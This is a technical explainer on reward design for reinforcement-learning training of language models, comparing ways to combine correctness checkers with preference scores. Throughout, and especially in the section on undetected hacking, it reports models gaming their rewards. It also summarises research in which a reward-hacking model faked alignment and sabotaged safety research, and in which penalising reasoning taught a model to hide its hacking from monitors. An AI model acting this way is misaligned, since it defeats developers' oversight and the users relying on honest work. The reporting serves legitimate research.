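Model judges can share blind spots, so people need to check their judgments at some point. Every two weeks, Reflection AI collected new human ratings of responses that its latest checkpoints and comparable outside models gave to 200 to 300 prompts. Five people judged each pair of responses, and the team averaged the three ratings that agreed most. It used the results to adjust both the generative reward model and a separate judge used for evaluation.

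The repetition mattered because people's preferences changed as the model improved. In early batches, their preferences depended most on how fully a response covered the request. Later, coverage counted for less and focus for more, so a scorer fitted once to the early labels would have kept rewarding extra material after people had stopped wanting it. Problems of this kind did affect training. Under the first version of the recipe, the model's conversational scores peaked early and then collapsed as the policy exploited its reward model. The scores rose throughout the final version, which combined stronger judges and reference responses with fixes for the hacks the team had found.

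At the end, the evaluation judge predicted that Beam would win 56.5% of comparisons with a rival model, GLM-5.2, and human raters gave it 56.3%. This agreement is reassuring but less exact than it looks, because chance alone moves a win rate by about 3 points in a sample of 250 comparisons, and errors in opposite directions can cancel in an average. This kind of calibration can rule out a large overall bias on the current model's responses, but it can't guarantee that the scorer will stay accurate once training has changed the policy.

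### Forecasting what a reward will amplify

Developers can predict some of that movement. GRPO reinforces responses that score above their group's average, so scoring the policy's responses before training shows which habits earn higher rewards. Reflection AI used this method to forecast how training would change its conversation and safety model, one of two specialists it later merged.

Suppose a behaviour, such as heavy use of headings, appears in a fraction $\pi$ of rollouts. (This $\pi$ is a proportion, not the policy.) Let $g$ be the difference between the average reward with and without the behaviour, in units of the standard deviation within a group. Advantages average zero, so rollouts with the behaviour have a mean advantage of $(1-\pi)g$ and the others $-\pi g$. Each type of rollout pushes the policy towards itself in proportion to its frequency times its mean advantage. The two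 pushes are $\pi(1-\pi)g$ and $-\pi(1-\pi)g$, and the difference between them drives the log-odds $L=\log\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}$:

$$\frac{dL}{dt}\approx 2\,\kappa\eta\,g\,\pi(1-\pi)$$

The constant $\kappa\eta$ describes how fast a given training recipe learns. Reflection AI fitted it once, on a completed run, and measured $\pi$ and $g$ at step 0 from a few dozen scored groups. Training will amplify the behaviour if $g$ is positive, suppress it if $g$ is negative, and leave it about as common as before if $g$ is near zero. With the same $g$, the log-odds of a behaviour found in half of all rollouts move 25 times as fast as those of one found in 1%.

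The same reasoning gives an equation for the reward itself, $dR/dt=\kappa\eta\,\sigma_R$, where $\sigma_R$ is the standard deviation of rewards within a group. The average reward can therefore rise faster when the rollouts differ more in reward. Across 318 training runs, the gains predicted by this equation had a correlation of 0.79 with the actual gains, explaining 62% of the variance. A simpler predictor, the best reward among several attempts at each prompt, had a correlation of 0.46 and explained 21%.

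Those correlations apply to gains in reward. Reflection AI reports that the first equation correctly predicted whether individual misbehaviours would increase or decrease under different reward functions. The team used such predictions to change rewards and filters before training, for example to suppress unnecessary formatting.

The forecast covers only behaviours that already occur and that someone has thought to measure. If a hack appears once in a thousand rollouts, a sample of 40 groups of eight will miss it 73% of the time. The equation also assumes that $g$ stays roughly constant, but a hack may bring more reward as the policy gets better at it. The forecast is most useful for common habits of style, and it does not replace adversarial testing for rare exploits.

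### What undetected hacking can lead to

A policy that learns to hack its reward may also misbehave outside the tasks it hacked. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic gave a pretrained model information about ways to hack, then trained it on coding environments from Anthropic's production training. The model learned to hack, as expected. In tests unrelated to earning reward on code, it also pretended to share its developers' aims, cooperated with malicious users and tried to sabotage safety research.

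Safety training on ordinary chat prompts made the model behave well in chat, but it still misbehaved when working as an agent. Three measures helped: preventing the hacking, making the safety training more varied, and telling the model during training that hacking was acceptable in that setting. The last removed the wider misbehaviour even though the model still hacked, which suggests that the harm came partly from the model learning to do something it classed as forbidden. The researchers gave the model information about hacks and selected the environments, so the study shows that hacking can lead to wider misbehaviour but does not estimate how often this happens in ordinary runs.

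Many developers look for hacking by reading the model's written reasoning, where a shortcut often appears before the model takes it. Penalising such passages too heavily can remove the signs of hacking without stopping it. Baker and colleagues at OpenAI showed this in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025). They trained a reasoning model on coding tasks and lowered the reward when a second language model found signs of hacking in its reasoning. Mild pressure of this kind helped. Under too much of it, the model still hacked at a significant rate, but its reasoning no longer showed the intention to do so, and anyone monitoring that reasoning would have seen an apparent improvement. The researchers therefore recommend against strong optimisation pressure on written reasoning, even if that means giving up some gains in behaviour.

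## Combining both signals in one score

A run that applies a checker and a preference scorer to the same prompt has to combine their scores into one advantage for each rollout. Even when both signals are accurate, the update can be bad if the formula lets one dominate the other.

For example, a policy writes four rollouts for one mathematics problem. The checker gives 1 to rollouts A and B, which are right, and 0 to C and D, which are wrong. The preference scorer rates A at 2, B at 6, C at 8 and D at 1. C is a polished wrong answer, and A is a right answer with a poor explanation.

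### Adding the two scores

The simplest design is a weighted sum,

$$r = w_c\,c + w_s\,s$$

where $c$ is the checker's result, $s$ is the preference score, and $w_c$ and $w_s$ are fixed weights. It is meant to prevent the policy from neglecting whatever a single signal leaves out. With both weights at 1, the four rewards are 3, 7, 8 and 1. Their mean is 4.75 and their standard deviation is 2.86, so GRPO gives A an advantage of −0.61, B +0.79, C +1.14 and D −1.31. The update promotes the polished wrong answer most and discourages a right one.

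The preference scores dominate because their standard deviation within the group is 2.86, compared with 0.5 for the checker's scores. *Decomposer* (2026), which trains a model to turn symbolic music into programs, states the general rule that if rewards are normalised after they are summed, the component with the highest variance can control the advantage, whatever weights the developer intended.

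A larger checker weight would correct the ranking in this group. With $w_s=1$, both right answers rank above both wrong ones once $w_c$ exceeds 6. But the scale of a learned score can change during training. When Tao and colleagues trained on a reward model alone, using problems whose answers are hard to check, the average score rose from below 5 to over 30 in the first 100 steps. Accuracy on a standard mathematics benchmark fell from about 75% at step 50 to below 20% at step 100. If the spread within groups grows with the average, a weight that was large enough at the start becomes too small.

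They also tested weighted sums, giving the checker 10%, 50% or 90% of the weight. The even split did best, scoring 58.7 on checkable tests and 61.4 on a benchmark of hard-to-check answers. Training on the checker alone gave 58.3 and 61.0, so adding the reward model this way gained almost nothing.

Verma describes a slower failure in a search agent with 4 billion parameters. Its reward added five parts: the overlap between the answer and the reference (F1), a bonus for using words from the retrieved passages, and penalties for too many searches, repeated searches and malformed tool calls. At step 500, the agent answered 26.8% of held-out questions exactly. By step 1,000, the training reward had risen to about 0.50, but accuracy had fallen to 19.9%. The run collapsed at step 1,302. Verma suspected truncated responses and doubled the maximum length, but the run collapsed again at step 1,416.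 The agent could score well on the four behavioural parts without answering correctly, and this was easier than raising F1. Changing the weights would have changed which mix of behaviours earned the most reward, but some mix would still have earned reward without a correct answer.

### Paying for quality only when the answer is right

Verma's remedy was to multiply the behavioural parts by a gate that depends on correctness:

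$$r = F_1 + F_1\,\sigma(F_1)\cdot b$$

Here $b$ is the weighted total of the behavioural parts and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function. The gate $F_1\sigma(F_1)$ is 0 for a completely wrong answer, 0.31 when F1 is 0.5, and 0.73 for a perfect match. A completely wrong answer now earns no reward for good behaviour. Verma chose a smooth gate over an on-off switch so that a nearly right answer would still earn some.

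In the four-rollout example, dividing the preference scores by 10 and using the results as $b$ gives rewards of 1.15, 1.44, 0 and 0. The advantages are +0.76, +1.21, −0.99 and −0.99, so both right answers gain, and B gains more.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, use a stricter version in which the whole reward is a product, $r = c\,D$. $D$ is the output of a discriminator, a second model that estimates the probability that a person wrote the response. The discriminator trains alongside the policy, so it can learn to recognise new habits as the policy acquires them. The expected reward splits into two factors:

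$$\mathbb{E}[c\,D] = P(c=1)\cdot\mathbb{E}[D\mid c=1]$$

If the checker's result (1 for a pass, 0 for a fail) is multiplied by the learned score, the expected reward is the share of answers that pass times the average score of those that pass. This needs no weight between the signals, but the learned score has to be positive and bounded. If it could be negative, the policy could raise its expected reward by being right less often. The zero point of an ordinary reward model's scale is arbitrary, so its scores have to be mapped to a fixed positive range first.

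Multiplying the two signals can penalize a correct answer for its style, which the separate F1 term avoids. With scores of 0.2 and 0.6 for A and B, the rewards are 0.2, 0.6, 0 and 0, and A's advantage is zero because its reward equals the group average. If B had scored 0.9, A would have fallen below the average and the update would have discouraged it despite its being correct.

Damani and colleagues tested the product on fixing bugs in competition programs, starting from a 7-billion-parameter model. Accuracy rose from 50% to 65%, about the same as with training on unit tests alone. The policy trained on tests alone rewrote whole programs, against the instructions in its prompt, while the policy trained on the product made small edits like those of human programmers. On a number puzzle with a deliberately faulty checker, training on the product raised true accuracy from 20% to 60%, while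 training on the checker alone ended in reward hacking. The gate can't have prevented that hacking, since the hacks passed the checker, but they probably received a low $D$ because they did not look like human solutions.

Gating prevents the policy from sacrificing correctness for a higher preference reward, but it doesn't help when every rollout fails, because the advantages are still all zero. Verma warns that a gate on a very hard task can leave the policy with nothing to learn from. When the checker wrongly rejects a correct answer, gating also removes that answer's preference reward.

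### Bounding preference scores within each correctness group

HERO, the method that Tao and colleagues presented at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2026, keeps the order that the checker sets and still ranks the wrong answers. It sorts a prompt's rollouts into those the checker accepted and those it rejected, then rescales the preference scores separately within each set:

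$$\hat r=\begin{cases}-\alpha+2\alpha\,\dfrac{s-s_{\min}}{s_{\max}-s_{\min}+\epsilon} & \text{if } c=0\\[2ex] 1-\beta+2\beta\,\dfrac{s-s_{\min}}{s_{\max}-s_{\min}+\epsilon} & \text{if } c=1\end{cases}$$

The minimum and maximum are over the rollout's own set, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Rejected answers receive between $-\alpha$ and $\alpha$, and accepted ones between $1-\beta$ and $1+\beta$. As long as $\alpha+\beta$ is below 1, no preference score can raise a rejected answer's reward above an accepted one's.

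With both ranges set to 0.05, A scores 0.95, B 1.05, C 0.05 and D −0.05. Their advantages are +0.90, +1.09, −0.90 and −1.09. This restores the correct order, and the preference scores still separate B from A and C from D.

HERO also multiplies every reward for a prompt by a weight that depends on how much the reward model's scores vary there:

$$w(\sigma_s)=w_{\min}+\frac{w_{\max}-w_{\min}}{1+e^{-k(\sigma_s-\bar\sigma)}}$$

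where $\sigma_s$ is the standard deviation of the prompt's scores and $\bar\sigma$ is its running average. The aim is to spend more of the update on prompts where the responses differ in quality. The main text sets the limits at 0.5 and 2 with $k=5$, while the appendix gives 0.4 and 3 with $k=6$.

### HERO's results

Tao and colleagues ran their main experiments on Qwen3-4B-Base, a small pretrained model that they first fine-tuned on 2,000 of its own correct answers. They then trained it with GRPO on 2,000 mathematics problems, sampling eight rollouts per problem. The checker was rule-based, and the reward model had 7 billion parameters. They repeated the comparison on problems that the checker handled badly, on an even mixture, and on a second model, OctoThinker-8B. Each cell below gives the average on four checkable benchmarks, then the average on two hard-to-check ones, which GPT models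 graded.

| Model and training problems | Reward model only | Checker only | HERO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, checkable | 56.4 / 54.6 | 58.3 / 57.1 | 62.0 / 66.3 |
| Qwen3-4B, hard to check | 55.1 / 53.7 | 47.4 / 54.2 | 56.8 / 56.5 |
| Qwen3-4B, mixed | 55.1 / 54.0 | 56.1 / 58.9 | 58.8 / 64.1 |
| OctoThinker-8B, checkable | 38.1 / 28.7 | 37.6 / 30.3 | 40.1 / 32.6 |
| OctoThinker-8B, hard to check | 35.4 / 30.9 | 34.6 / 27.8 | 41.0 / 34.6 |
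| OctoThinker-8B, mixed | 35.6 / 30.1 | 35.4 / 28.2 | 40.2 / 33.2 |

HERO has the highest average in all twelve comparisons. For Qwen3-4B, its smallest advantage is 1.7 points over the reward model, on checkable tests after training on hard-to-check problems. Part of the gain elsewhere may come from making up for a weak checker. When Tao and colleagues trained on checkable problems and replaced the rules with a 7-billion-parameter language model that judged the answers, the policy scored 62.5 on the hard-to-check tests. This was 5.4 points higher than with the rules, compared with HERO's 9.2-point lead. The change did not improve the policy's score on the checkable tests, which was 58.1.

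The reward model's scores after training on hard-to-check problems and after training on mixed problems are identical to the decimal on all four checkable benchmarks, which looks like a copying error.

In the ablations, ranking only the rejected answers, with a flat reward of 1 for accepted ones, raised the checkable score from 59.4 to 61.4 and the hard-to-check score from 62.2 to 68.4. Ranking the accepted answers contributed less. A range of 0.05 worked best on checkable tasks, while mixed tasks did better with 0.1 or 0.2. Using a reward model with 72 billion parameters gave a checkable score of 62.8 and a hard-to-check score of 71.4, compared with 62.0 and 73.2 for the smaller one. The hard-to-check figures in this comparison, and in the earlier test of weighted sums, come from a single benchmark of 250 questions, so 73.2 is not comparable with the 66.3 in the table. The larger reward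 model brought no clear benefit, and its 1.8-point deficit is well within chance with so few questions.

Some evidence supports the reward model's ranking. Tao and colleagues took the rollouts from one training step and measured how often the reward model scored an accepted answer above a rejected one from the same group. The median was 92% and the mean 79%, with close to random performance in 14% of groups. However, HERO already takes the order between accepted and rejected answers from the checker, and this measurement doesn't test how well the reward model orders answers that are all wrong.

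### What division by the standard deviation does to HERO

HERO bounds the rewards, but the policy learns from advantages, and GRPO's usual normalisation removes any shift or scale that all the rewards in a group share.

Suppose the checker had rejected all four rollouts in the example. HERO would give them rewards of −0.036, 0.021, 0.050 and −0.050. Subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation gives advantages of −0.79, +0.61, +1.31 and −1.14, the same as training on the preference scores alone. The wrong answer with the highest preference score is reinforced more strongly than B, a right answer, was in the mixed group. Changing the range from 0.05 to 0.2 doesn't alter these advantages, and preference scores as close together as 2.00, 2.04, 2.06 and 1.99 also produce them. The bound meant to limit the reward model's influence therefore has no effect in groups where the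 checker gives every rollout the same result.

The prompt weight disappears in the same way. It multiplies every reward in the group, so it multiplies the standard deviation too and cancels.

Without the division, both parts work as intended. The advantages in the all-wrong group are at most 0.05 in size, while those in the mixed group are about 0.5, so an all-wrong group has roughly a tenth of the influence of a mixed one. The prompt weight also keeps its effect.

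The paper's hyperparameter tables list GRPO in the verl training library, but they don't show whether advantages were divided by the standard deviation. The library's GRPO code divides unless the user turns this off. The reweighting ablation can therefore be read in more than one way. Adding the weight raised the scores from 60.8 to 62.0 on checkable tests and from 69.4 to 73.2 on the hard-to-check benchmark. If the division was on and the code followed the published formula, the weight could not have changed the updates, and the gain must be due to chance. If the division was off, the gain may be real. The code may also have applied the weight after computing the advantages, as the name "advantage reweighting" suggests. In that case the weight would affect the updates, but the bound in all-wrong groups would have no effect.

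The overall comparison with the checker and the reward model holds either way, because it measures the code that was run. But it remains uncertain why HERO works, and a developer who copies only the formula could get a different method. Printing the advantages for one group in which every answer is wrong, before a run, shows which version the code implements. Leaving out the division also has risks, as the next design's experiments show.

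### Normalising each signal separately

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, start from a different fault in the plain sum. Suppose a group has two rollouts and two yes-or-no rewards. If one rollout earns nothing and the other earns one reward, GRPO's advantages are −1 and +1. If the other earns both rewards, they are still −1 and +1, although it did better. Their method computes a separate advantage for each reward $k$, adds these up, and then rescales over the whole batch:

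$$A_{k,i}=\frac{r_{k,i}-\text{mean}(r_k)}{\text{std}(r_k)},\qquad A_i=\sum_k w_k A_{k,i},\qquad \hat A_i=\frac{A_i-\text{mean}_{\text{batch}}(A)}{\text{std}_{\text{batch}}(A)+\epsilon}$$

In the second case the first two steps give −2 and +2, so the difference is preserved. The last step stops advantages from growing as developers add more rewards. The method does not recover every distinction. For example, if three rollouts have first rewards of 1, 1, 0 and second rewards of 0, 0, 1, GDPO with equal weights gives them all zero advantage, because the two sets of normalised values are opposites and cancel. Liu and colleagues use this example but state that the advantages would be nonzero.

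Normalising the signals separately also solves the plain sum's scale problem, because both signals then have the same spread, but it does not guarantee that right answers rank first. The table applies the designs to the same four rollouts. The gated rows use preference scores divided by 10. The GDPO rows omit the batch step, which would rescale each row without changing any sign.

| Design | A (right, 2) | B (right, 6) | C (wrong, 8) | D (wrong, 1) |
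|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | −0.61 | +0.79 | +1.14 | −1.31 |
| Correctness plus gated preference | +0.76 | +1.21 | −0.99 | −0.99 |
| Product of correctness and preference | 0.00 | +1.63 | −0.82 | −0.82 |
| HERO, ranges of 0.05 | +0.90 | +1.09 | −0.90 | −1.09 |
| GDPO, equal weights | +0.21 | +1.61 | +0.31 | −2.14 |
| GDPO with gated preference | +1.00 | +2.63 | −1.82 | −1.82 |

With equal weights, GDPO still encourages C, and slightly more than it encourages A. Cutting the preference weight below 0.76 makes C's advantage negative in this group, but other groups would need different weights. In an all-wrong group, the checker's term is zero and the preference term keeps its full size, so GDPO has the same weakness there as HERO with the division.

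Liu and colleagues report that GDPO outperformed GRPO in three settings, all with rewards computed by programs. In the first, models of 1.5 and 3 billion parameters learned to call software tools, with one reward for correct calls and another for correct format. Averaged over five training runs, the smaller model reached 32.8% accuracy with GDPO and 30.2% with GRPO, and it used the right format 80.7% of the time with GDPO and 76.3% with GRPO. The larger model's accuracy was 1.7 points higher with GDPO. When they ran GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation, the smaller model never learned the format, scoring 0%. The correctness reward ran from −3 to 3 and the format reward only from 0 to 1, which may be why the format signal was lost. HERO's two signals are closer in scale, but the result shows that dropping the division can do harm.

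The second setting rewarded correct answers to mathematics problems and responses of at most 4,000 tokens. On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), GDPO beat GRPO by 6.3 points on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, 2.9 on a 7-billion one and 2.3 on a 4-billion one. Both methods lowered all three models' AIME scores in exchange for shorter answers, but GDPO lowered them less. Across five benchmarks and three models, GDPO was more accurate than GRPO in ten of the 15 comparisons, less accurate in four and tied in one. It also kept more responses within the token limit.

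Liu and colleagues also compared lowering the weight on the length reward with gating it, so that only correct answers received it. Halving the weight barely changed how often the 7-billion-parameter model exceeded the limit, because length was much easier to satisfy than correctness. Only a cut to a quarter had a clear effect. With the gate, AIME accuracy rose from 50.2% to 53.3% with GRPO and from 53.1% to 57.7% with GDPO. Only the gated GDPO model beat the untrained model's 55.4%. More responses exceeded the limit, however, and with GDPO the share rose from 0.2% to 12.3%. The gate affected accuracy on this benchmark about as much as the choice of normalisation did. In the third setting, on code, GDPO had higher pass rates than GRPO with two rewards. With three, pass rates were about equal, but GDPO produced fewer responses over the limit and slightly fewer programs that crashed.

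*Decomposer* and *Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging* (2026), which trains a search agent, have since adopted GDPO. Verma, however, calls it "the per-channel idea that failed". In four runs, the number of turns per episode jumped and the reward collapsed about 15 steps later. One possible cause is that separate normalisation magnifies signals that hardly vary. If a single rollout in a group of eight repeats a search, its advantage for that penalty is −2.65, as large in magnitude as the advantage of a lone correct answer. An agent with several such penalties could learn mostly from rare lapses. Liu and colleagues used two or three rewards and mostly short tasks, which would fit their different results, but neither they nor Verma tested this explanation.

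### How much the small runs can show

Run-to-run variation limits what most of these comparisons can establish. Apart from the five tool-calling runs, the reported gains come from single training runs, and two runs with identical settings can end several points apart. Averaging many sampled answers per question, as Tao's and Liu's teams both do, reduces measurement noise but does not show what score a second training run would reach. The 2024 AIME benchmark has only 30 questions, so a 2.3-point gain equals less than one question.

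Verma's account shows how large measurement error alone can be. A checkpoint that scored 66.7% on about 36 trivia questions scored 55.6% on 500. Two evaluations with 500 questions per benchmark gave the same model averages of 30.8% and 23.1%, and Verma could not reconcile them. That gap is larger than the fall from 26.8% to 19.9% that first suggested the linear reward was being hacked. The later collapse is harder to attribute to measurement error, but its cause is less certain than Verma's account makes it seem. The final recipe included both the gate and a control on the policy's randomness. When Verma later removed only the gate, the run declined but did not collapse.

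A single collapse shows developers a failure to watch for, but not how often the design fails or which of several changes prevented the next failure. Verma's four failed runs therefore don't refute GDPO. The gains of Liu and colleagues don't show that GDPO would help with a learned preference score, because they never used one. The case for gating is stronger because it draws on several experiments. Verma's search agent, the length experiment and the bug-fixing policy all improved on their ungated or checker-only counterparts, either in accuracy or in the quality the gate was meant to protect. The four-rollout arithmetic also explains why gating should help. None of these experiments compares a gate with HERO on the same task.

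### Auxiliary rewards that fade out

Developers can also use an extra reward early in training and then remove it. Moonshot AI did this for the model described in the Kimi Team's *Kimi K2.5* (2026), which can act as an orchestrator that splits a task among several copies of a model working in parallel. Only the orchestrator learns, and the sub-agents stay frozen. Its reward is

$$r=\lambda_1\,r_{\text{parallel}}+\lambda_2\,r_{\text{finish}}+r_{\text{perf}}$$

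where $r_{\text{perf}}$ measures success on the whole task. Each of the other terms addresses one failure. An untrained orchestrator tends to do everything itself and so never finds out whether splitting the work would help, and $r_{\text{parallel}}$ pays it for creating sub-agents. That creates a new way to cheat, which is to launch many sub-agents with nothing useful to do, so $r_{\text{finish}}$ pays for subtasks that are completed. Both weights fall to zero over the course of training. Kimi's own announcement presents this as a shift from encouraging parallel work to rewarding success.

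A simple example shows why the weights have to fall. Suppose the orchestrator succeeds at a task 80% of the time when it works alone and 60% of the time when it splits the task, and splitting earns a bonus of 0.3. Splitting then has an expected reward of 0.9, compared with 0.8 for working alone, so the policy learns to split even though it fails more often. Once the bonus drops below 0.2, working alone has the higher expected reward. On tasks where splitting does raise the success rate, the policy keeps splitting without the bonus.

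The Kimi Team reports that training accuracy and the amount of parallel work rose together. On broad search tasks, the finished system scored 79.0%, against 72.8% for a single agent, and was up to 4.5 times as fast. Those figures support training an orchestrator, but they don't isolate the effect of fading the weights, because the comparison is with a single agent rather than a run that kept the weights constant. Zhang (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, calls Kimi's system the clearest public example of a trained orchestrator, but treats the figures for its scale as company-reported rather than independently reproduced.

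Fading out a reward during training suits behaviour that is only a means to success, such as trying parallel work. Preference scores, however, usually measure something the developer wants in the finished model. If their weight falls to zero, the last part of training no longer rewards clear explanations over confusing ones, and the policy can lose what it learned earlier.

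## Training on the signals in separate stages or separate models

Developers can also avoid combining the scores. They can use a checker for some prompts and a preference scorer for others, train on one kind of reward and then the other, or train a separate model on each and merge the models. None of these designs needs a weight between correctness and preference. But the result is still a single model, so what it learns from one signal can undo what it learned from the other.

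### Choosing the scorer by prompt

In this design, the trainer mixes checkable and open-ended prompts in one run and chooses a scorer for each prompt. Moonshot AI trained Kimi K2 this way in 2025. Programs scored its answers in domains such as mathematics and code, while the model itself judged open-ended responses against rubrics. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on six open models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes a similar run with 15,000 prompts for instruction following and factual recall. Programs counted how many testable constraints a response met, and a language model judged responses against rubrics. On answerable factual questions, a correct answer earned 1, an admission of not knowing earned 0.25, and a wrong answer earned 0.

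GRPO suits this design because it normalises scores only within the rollouts for one prompt, so the checker and the preference scorer can use very different scales in the same run. A wrong answer to a mathematics problem also gets no reward for being polished.

The drawback is that the policy learns from a checkable prompt only what the program measures. Reflection AI found that when programs alone scored its instruction-following prompts, the model met the stated constraints but circumvented the user's actual request. For those prompts, the team had to go back to a gated combination, rewarding a response only if it passed the program and a judge found that it addressed the request.

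The balance between the signals can also shift during a run. If half the prompts are checkable and 60% of their groups are all correct or all incorrect, the preference prompts supply 71% of the groups that produce a gradient. That share grows as the policy solves more of the checkable problems consistently.

Habits also spread from one kind of prompt to another. This can happen even when each kind has a suitable scorer, because the scorer doesn't measure how training on its prompts affects responses to the others. Some of Reflection AI's tool-use tasks required the model to ask a simulated user for missing information. After training on them, the model also asked unnecessary questions in ordinary conversation. The team had to add two graders to its conversational reward, one to penalise superfluous content such as needless follow-ups and the other to penalise responses that withheld an answer.

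### Training on one reward after the other

Two influential recipes used mostly opposite orders. The *Tulu 3* team first tuned its models on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, then trained them with verifiable rewards. DeepSeek fine-tuned R1 on a small set of readable reasoning examples, ran reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, fine-tuned again on a broader mixture, and ran a final reinforcement learning stage. According to the version of the paper published in *Nature* in 2025, that final stage lasted 1,700 steps. DeepSeek added general prompts and preference rewards only for the last 400, because longer training on learned preference rewards could lead to reward hacking. Checkers still scored the reasoning prompts during those 400 steps, so the scorer depended on the prompt.

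Training in stages lets developers tune the reward, response length and stopping point for each stage, but it risks *catastrophic forgetting*, where training on a new task overwrites what the model learned from an earlier one. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), from NVIDIA, trained models of 8 and 14 billion parameters first on preference rewards, then on instruction following, mathematics, code and software engineering. Preference training came first because it made responses less wordy and repetitive, which left more room for useful reasoning within a fixed length limit. In these experiments, later stages rarely lowered scores on the tasks trained earlier and sometimes raised them.

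The report gives several reasons for this. Supervised fine-tuning on a new task no longer includes examples from the old one, but in reinforcement learning the model generates its own training text, so old behaviour keeps appearing as long as it remains useful. The update also pushes the model towards higher reward without requiring one exact response. The rewards overlap too, since fewer invented facts and less repetition help in most domains. The report expects forgetting where two rewards conflict on similar prompts, for example when one is higher for short responses and the other for detailed steps.

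*Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), NVIDIA's next model, changed the order of the stages and reports that the best order depends on the model. Instruction-following training now came first because it could lower scores on ArenaHard, a benchmark of human preference, while the later preference stage barely affected instruction following. The next stage covered several checkable domains, with no visible loss on the benchmarks tracked. Training on preferences, long documents, code and software engineering came later.

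Even with this order, the team saw noticeable fluctuations between domains. Some stages with verifiable rewards shortened the model's reasoning and could hurt its mathematics. Preference training could somewhat weaken instruction following, although the same report elsewhere calls that effect negligible. NVIDIA therefore added a stage that trained the current model to imitate its best earlier checkpoints. For mathematics, the teacher was the checkpoint from before any reinforcement learning. This stage raised the 2025 AIME score from 89.9% to 92.0%, which the report describes as teacher-level. The earlier stages therefore seem to have lowered the score by about two points, a small loss on such a short test. Later stages do not routinely erase earlier gains, but a good order alone did not prevent every loss.

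### Separate teachers, merged by distillation

*On-policy distillation*, which NVIDIA used for repair, can also replace mixed training. A student model writes its own responses and learns to match the token probabilities that one or more teachers give at each point in them. DeepSeek ended the training of DeepSeek-V3.2 with a mixed reinforcement stage. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes how the company replaced that stage entirely with on-policy distillation for the successor model. DeepSeek trained specialists for different domains, each with supervised fine-tuning followed by GRPO, and then distilled more than ten of them into one student.

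DeepSeek scored easily checked tasks with rules or test cases. For the others, it dropped scalar reward models and had the policy judge responses against rubrics, while also training it to judge well. This training is an important difference from Dash and colleagues' self-judging experiment, where the judge became more lenient as the policy's reward rose.

Reflection AI divided Beam's training between two teacher models. The agentic teacher learned mainly from checkable work such as software engineering, mathematics and search. The alignment teacher learned safety, instruction following, accuracy and conversation from a mix of programs, rubrics and generative reward models that the team calibrated against people. Both started from the same checkpoint, but the alignment runs were shorter because the goals often conflicted and the subjective rewards needed frequent adjustment.

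One of the alignment rewards shows why these adjustments were necessary. For factual questions, a correct answer earned 1, an abstention 0.5 and a wrong answer 0, so answering earned more on average than abstaining only when the chance of being right was above 50%. An earlier version had five levels and distinguished confident answers from hedged ones, but the policy learned to exploit the way the judge inferred confidence from wording, so the team simplified the scale. The final reward reduced confident errors without teaching the model new facts. Before training, the model gave wrong answers at high reasoning effort to 41% of the test questions it declined at low effort. After training, the figure was 12%.

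### How the distillation loss works

For each task, Beam's student writes eight rollouts. The trainer picks one teacher for each rollout according to the type of task, and that teacher reads the finished text. At every position, the teacher computes a probability for each token that could come next, and the trainer compares these with the student's probabilities at the same position. The loss is the average difference over all the trainable tokens in the batch:

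$$L(\theta)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\sum_{t} D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x_i,y_{i,<t})\,\big\|\,\pi_{T_i}(\cdot\mid x_i,y_{i,<t})\big)$$

Here $i$ runs over the rollouts, $t$ over the tokens in each rollout, $N$ is the total number of tokens, $\pi_\theta$ is the student and $\pi_{T_i}$ is the teacher chosen for rollout $i$. GRPO's penalty also uses the KL divergence, but here the trainer computes it over the whole vocabulary instead of estimating it from the sampled tokens. Suppose only three tokens are possible. The student gives them probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the teacher gives 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1. The divergence is $0.6\log 2+0.3\log 0.5+0=0.21$. Reducing it lowers the student's probability for the first token and raises it for the second, and the loss reaches zero when the two distributions agree.

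A version that takes less compute uses only the token the student wrote, with $\log\pi_T-\log\pi_\theta$ as its advantage. In the example, this is −0.69 if the student wrote the first token, +0.69 for the second and 0 for the third. These values are right on average but noisy, since a single sample estimates the divergence as 0.69, −0.69 or 0 when the true value is 0.21. DeepSeek found that this noise often made training unstable and used the whole vocabulary instead. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* used the single-token version successfully, increasing the learning rate gradually at the start because the early gradients were large.

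The full version has to handle more than 100,000 probabilities per position. DeepSeek and Reflection AI avoided storing them by saving the teacher's much smaller internal state and recomputing the probabilities when needed. Reflection AI's full version took about as long to run as its sampled one.

Distillation gives a training signal at every token, whereas a reward gives one number per rollout. On ArenaHard's hard prompts, NVIDIA's student model rose from 71.5 to 85.5 after 52 steps of distillation, while direct preference training reached 80.7 after 160. On creative writing, the two methods finished at 71.0 and 71.2. The comparison excludes the compute used to train the preference teacher, so it shows that copying a skill takes fewer steps than learning it, but not that the whole process uses less compute.

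Beam's student receives no external reward during this stage, so correct answers and good conversational replies don't need to be scored on the same scale. But there is also no independent check on the teachers. If the alignment teacher has learned to exploit its judge, the student learns to do the same. *Replay, Don't Resample* (2026) reports that MiMo-V2-Flash, another model merged from specialists, combined the teacher's signal with a reward for the outcome, which provides an independent check.

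### Choosing a teacher for each task

Reflection AI sent all mathematics, code and search tasks to the agentic teacher, and all conversation, safety and factual calibration tasks to the alignment teacher. It assigned instruction-following and long-document tasks to either teacher with equal probability, and split some tool-use tasks 60 to 40 in favour of the agentic teacher.

A split of this kind makes the student compromise at the level of tokens. If the trainer picks the agentic teacher with probability $r$, the distribution over tokens $v$ with the lowest expected loss at a given position is

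$$\pi^*(v)\propto \pi_{\text{agentic}}(v)^{\,r}\;\pi_{\text{alignment}}(v)^{\,1-r}$$

With $r=0.5$ and two possible tokens, if the teachers give the first token probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5, the student learns to give it 0.75. If either teacher gives a token a probability near zero, the student will also rarely use it. This compromise suits shared tasks on which the teachers mostly agree. Where their strategies are incompatible, the routing probability sets the trade-off between them, as the weight does in a combined score, and the developer has to choose it.

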